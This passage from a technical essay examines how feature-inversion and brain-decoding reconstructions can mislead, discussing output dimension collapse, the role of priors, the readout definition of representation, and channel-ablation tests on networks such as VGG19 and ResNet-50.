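ŷ = Σᵢ mᵢ yᵢ

where ŷ is the predicted feature vector, yᵢ are the feature vectors of the training photographs, and mᵢ are weights that depend on the brain activity. If the training vectors are all mixtures of (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), for instance, the third number will always be zero, whatever the person sees. Shirakawa and colleagues call this output dimension collapse. To test for it, they removed one group of photographs at a time from the training set. The features predicted for the missing group drifted towards other groups, and for many groups the translator never identified the right one.

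Pairwise identification, a common measure of success, hides this problem. It counts a prediction as correct if it is closer to the true photograph than to another one from the test set. Suppose a method always tells k equally common categories apart but can only guess between photographs in the same category. Its expected score is 1 − 1/(2k), which is 75% for two categories and nearly 99% for 40. A method can therefore score high even if its reconstructions get only the category right.

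Shirakawa and colleagues use Bayes' rule to explain why people find realistic reconstructions convincing. Realism was reasonable evidence of faithfulness when it was hard to produce, but it no longer is. Suppose one reconstruction in ten is faithful, and all the faithful ones look realistic. If only 1% of the unfaithful ones look realistic, 92% of the realistic ones are faithful. If a strong generator makes 90% of the unfaithful ones look realistic, only 11% of the realistic ones are faithful.

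Another of their checks leaves out the brain and gives each generator the photograph's true features, which makes it ordinary feature inversion. The diffusion methods produced images with the right meaning but a different appearance, so their pictures would not have been faithful even with a perfect translator and no scanner noise. iCNN's images came close to the originals.

The study used only one person from each dataset, and the researchers judged many of the pictures by eye. Two of them had helped to develop iCNN in an earlier study, which also produced the Deeprecon dataset. Deeprecon has only about 8,000 brain responses per person, so a shortage of data may explain some of the diffusion methods' decline, though iCNN still worked with the same data.

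The inversion procedure can also add detail if it has another source of information about the photograph. Suppose an encoder applies a ReLU to each of four pixels and adds up the results. For the row (0, 4, 8, 0), the code is the single number 12, which contains no information about position. Multiplying 12 by the derivative of the code with respect to each pixel gives (0, 12, 12, 0), because a ReLU's derivative is one where its output is positive and zero where its output is zero. The bright pixels are in the right place, but their position came from the derivatives, much as DeconvNet's switches supply positions that aren't in the activation.

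*Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (Shu, 2026) uses derivatives in a similar way. It sends a layer's activations backwards through the encoder's derivatives, calculated for the photograph itself. At several points, small correctors normalise each channel and apply a learned scale and offset. Shu trains only these scales and offsets, to make the final picture resemble the photograph. They can store very little about what photographs look like, which is an advantage over an ordinary decoder.

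To see what the training contributes, Shu ran the method on a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, with 185 photographs of pets.

| Correctors | Correlation with the photograph | Contrast relative to the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.217 | 0.081 |
| Untrained | 0.009 | 0.069 |
| None | −0.038 | 0.003 |

Pictures made with untrained correctors had almost as much contrast as those made with trained ones, but practically no resemblance to the photograph. Visible structure in a picture is therefore no evidence that the structure came from the photograph. Trained correctors did much better, but their pictures' correlation with the photograph was still weak at 0.217, so a linear fit to the picture would account for about 5% of the variance in the photograph's pixels.

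All three conditions used the trained encoder, so the comparison doesn't show which information the encoder keeps because of its training. Testing that would require repeating the procedure, including training the correctors, on an encoder with random weights.

The same control tests one of Shu's main claims, that inverting a single deep channel of a convolutional network recovers the whole scene. Part of the evidence is that the picture's energy spreads across the frame. On a scale where 1 means perfectly even, the spread for ConvNeXt was 0.894 with trained correctors and 0.869 with untrained ones, so it comes mostly from the method. Resemblance to the original image does depend on training the correctors. On SSIM, a measure of structural similarity that is 1 for identical images, the full reconstructions scored 0.378 with trained correctors and only 0.014 with untrained ones.

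Even the resemblance may not come from the deep channel. The derivatives depend on which units were active in every earlier layer, and those layers still contain the layout of the scene. Shu's comparison with other methods is therefore uneven, because the other methods receive only the activations being inverted. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Shu's method had an SSIM of 0.417, compared with 0.159 for a trained decoder and 0.075 for Mahendran and Vedaldi's search. One could test where the resemblance comes from by sending the activations from one photograph back through the derivatives for another and seeing which photograph appears.

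### Pictures that show less than the code

Shirakawa and colleagues also inverted successive layers of VGG19 in three ways. By adjusting the pixels directly, they recovered the photograph with reasonable accuracy up to about the 11th of the 19 layers. They reached the 13th layer with an untrained generator network as a weak prior, and the 15th with a generator trained on photographs. If they had only adjusted the pixels directly, they might have concluded that the network discards the image's appearance after layer 11.

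The stronger prior could have added some of what it appeared to recover, so the better pictures don't show how much the deeper codes contain. A more direct test is to choose one property, train a classifier to predict it from the code, and train another to predict it from the reconstruction. Furutanpey and Bunte (2026) did this in *On Task Scope and Information Retention in Source Coding* with two blue birds, the indigo bunting and the blue grosbeak. One difference between them is a chestnut patch on the grosbeak's wing.

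To invert the outputs of ResNet-50's last four blocks, they trained a decoder for each block on ImageNet photographs to minimise squared pixel error. In their example pictures, the chestnut patch becomes less visible at later blocks. They then trained classifiers on photographs of 200 bird species, using either the features or the decoded pictures as input. They tested the classifiers on 30 photographs of each of the two species, where guessing would be right half the time. The table gives the average of two classifiers in each case.

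| Block | Read from the features | Read from the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 96.7% | 90.0% |
| 14 | 95.8% | 85.8% |
| 15 | 93.3% | 87.5% |
| 16 | 93.3% | 82.5% |

At block 16, the classifiers given the features made four mistakes in 60, while those given the pictures made ten or eleven. With so few photographs, the size of the gap is uncertain, but both feature classifiers did better than both picture classifiers at every block. The feature classifiers' accuracy fell only slightly between blocks 13 and 16, so the patch fades mostly because the decoder failed to show information still in the features.

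This is unsurprising, because the decoder was trained to minimise squared error, and the patch is such a small part of the picture that getting it wrong adds little to that error. Furutanpey and Bunte point out that a reconstruction preserves only the distinctions that its error measure penalises losing. The prior may have made the mistake more likely, because ImageNet has a class for indigo buntings but none for blue grosbeaks. When the activations leave the wing ambiguous, the decoder would therefore tend to produce a bunting's.

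The 82.5% accuracy for the pictures is a lower limit, because a better classifier might find traces of the species that this one missed. It is well above chance even though the patch is hard to see. The classifiers may also have relied on other differences between the birds, so their accuracy shows that the features distinguish the species but doesn't show that they record the wing patch.

### Recoverability as a definition

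If what one can recover from a code depends on the method, one response is to include the method in the definition of what the code represents. *Readout Representation* proposes fixing a readout procedure π, such as feature inversion, and defining a code h as representing s whenever π(h) = s. On the usual view, a code represents the image that produced it. The readout definition also allows for dreams and illusions, in which brain activity corresponds to something the eyes aren't seeing.

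It also means that many codes can represent one photograph, including codes that no image would produce. To find out how many, the paper adds random noise to the codes of 64 photographs and inverts the results with the deep image prior. An inversion succeeds if the correlation between the recovered and original pixels is above 0.9. The "representation size" is the largest distance (one minus the correlation) between the noisy and clean codes at which inversion still succeeds.

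These distances correspond to a lot of noise. To produce a distance c, the noise must have about 1/(1 − c)² − 1 times the variance of the code. At a distance of 0.7, the noise has about ten times the variance of the code, yet inversion from VGG19's early layers still succeeded.

The tolerance might come from the deep image prior, which is good at removing noise. The paper therefore includes a control without an encoder, which adds noise to the photograph's pixels and fits the deep image prior to the noisy picture.

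| What the noise was added to | Representation size |
|---|---|
| Pixels, no encoder | 0.32 |
| VGG19, first convolution of block 1 | 0.81 |
| VGG19, first convolution of block 2 | 0.78 |
| VGG19, first convolution of block 3 | 0.73 |
| VGG19, first convolution of block 4 | 0.40 |
| VGG19, first convolution of block 5 | 0.11 |

The paper concludes that the prior alone can't explain the high values in the early and middle layers, and attributes them to redundancy. A rough calculation supports this. At the usual input size, VGG19's first convolution outputs about 21 numbers for every pixel value. If these were independent noisy copies of that value, averaging them would divide the noise variance by 21. The prior alone can handle noise of about 1.2 times the picture's variance, so with averaging it should handle about 25 times. This corresponds to a distance of 0.80, close to the measured 0.81.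 The high value therefore seems to show mainly that the layer has many more numbers than the image, and is only weak evidence about what the network has learned.

The prior may also explain why images of pure random noise had a representation size of zero at every layer. The paper links this to the nature of the image and to how well the model has learned it. But the deep image prior works by delaying the reconstruction of noise, so it would be bad at recovering a noise image from any code. Repeating the pixel control with noise images would show whether the encoder contributes to this result. The paper also found larger sizes for photographs that VGG19 classified correctly than for those it misclassified, especially in later layers, but it tested only eight photographs of each kind.

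A drawback of this definition is that what a code represents now depends on the readout. If the picture decoded from a photograph of a grosbeak lacks the chestnut patch, the code misrepresents the bird when the decoder is the readout. The same code represents the bird accurately when the readout is a direct classifier that names the species correctly. A HOG description would also count as representing green grass if a decoder coloured the grass green.

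The paper excludes readouts that return the same answer for every input by requiring correct and different answers for at least two inputs. This condition is very weak, since a generator that reconstructed two photographs correctly and invented the rest would satisfy it. The definition works better with a readout that adds little information of its own, which is why the paper avoids pretrained generators.

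### Information present and information used

Recovering information from a layer's activations doesn't show whether later layers use it. For example, ResNet-50's features separate the two bird species, and a new classifier can use that difference to tell them apart. But the original classifier has no output for blue grosbeak, so it can't use the difference to name both species.

In another example, the 995 smallest of AlexNet's class scores mattered most to Dosovitskiy and Brox's reconstructions, even though the network's answer is the class with the largest score.

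To find out whether a network uses something, one has to change it and see whether the output changes. Shu did this for channels that seem to favour one part of an animal. For one photograph of a Birman cat, Shu inverted each channel separately and measured what share of the resulting picture's energy fell on the tail. Shu then removed channels in order of this share and recorded the probability that the network gave to "Birman" for all the test photographs of that breed.

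| Order of removal | Probability of "Birman" with 70% of channels removed |
|---|---|
| Highest share on the tail first | 0.61 |
| Random order, average of 50 | 0.83 |
| Lowest share on the tail first | 0.88 |

The channels that emphasised the tail mattered more to the classification than the others. This is evidence that the inversions pick out something the network uses, and it is stronger than a picture alone because it involves the layers after the code.

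But it doesn't show that the network uses the tail. Removing a channel removes everything it carries, which by Shu's own account includes information about the whole scene. The top-ranked channels might also have stronger activations or larger weights in the classifier. Comparing groups of channels matched for both would help rule that out. One could also edit the tail in the photographs and check whether the probability changes. The test covers one region and one breed, so it provides little evidence of how often such rankings would work.

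### Measuring the prior's share

Using a prior is still reasonable, because a search without one mostly returns noise, as late-layer metamers show. Learning how an ordinary network handles photographs therefore requires some assumption about natural images, and researchers can measure how much that assumption contributes to the reconstruction.

The controls support this reply best for early and middle layers. Direct pixel searches recovered photographs from the first 11 or so layers of VGG19, so the prior can't have supplied most of what those pictures show. The pixel control in *Readout Representation* supports the same conclusion for the first three blocks. Weak priors are also enough when the data determine most of the image, as when a generator trained on bedroom images recovered faces.

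The reply is weaker for deep layers. In VGG19's fifth block, the representation size is 0.11, below the 0.32 that the prior achieves with no encoder, so this control gives no sign that the network adds tolerance to noise. Between the 11th and 15th layers, where people most want to know what the network has kept, how much of the photograph appears in the reconstruction depends on the choice of prior.

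A single figure for the prior's share would be misleading, because many details require both the activations and the prior. In the four-pixel example, the code fixes the sum of the first pair at 4, and the prior's preference for equal pixels makes each of the two 2.

It makes more sense to measure one property at a time, comparing how accurately it can be guessed without the code, read from the reconstruction, and read directly from the code. At ResNet-50's last block, the two birds can be identified correctly 50% of the time by guessing, 82.5% from the reconstruction and 93.3% from the code. The reconstruction therefore provides about three quarters of the improvement over guessing that the code provides. For the colour of grass, guessing might be right 95% of the time, so a green lawn in a reconstruction would be almost no evidence about what the code contains.

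Such a comparison requires labelled photographs and a property chosen in advance. Reconstructed images can be inspected without either, so they can reveal properties nobody was looking for. For example, Dosovitskiy and Brox found that AlexNet's class scores still contain information about colour.
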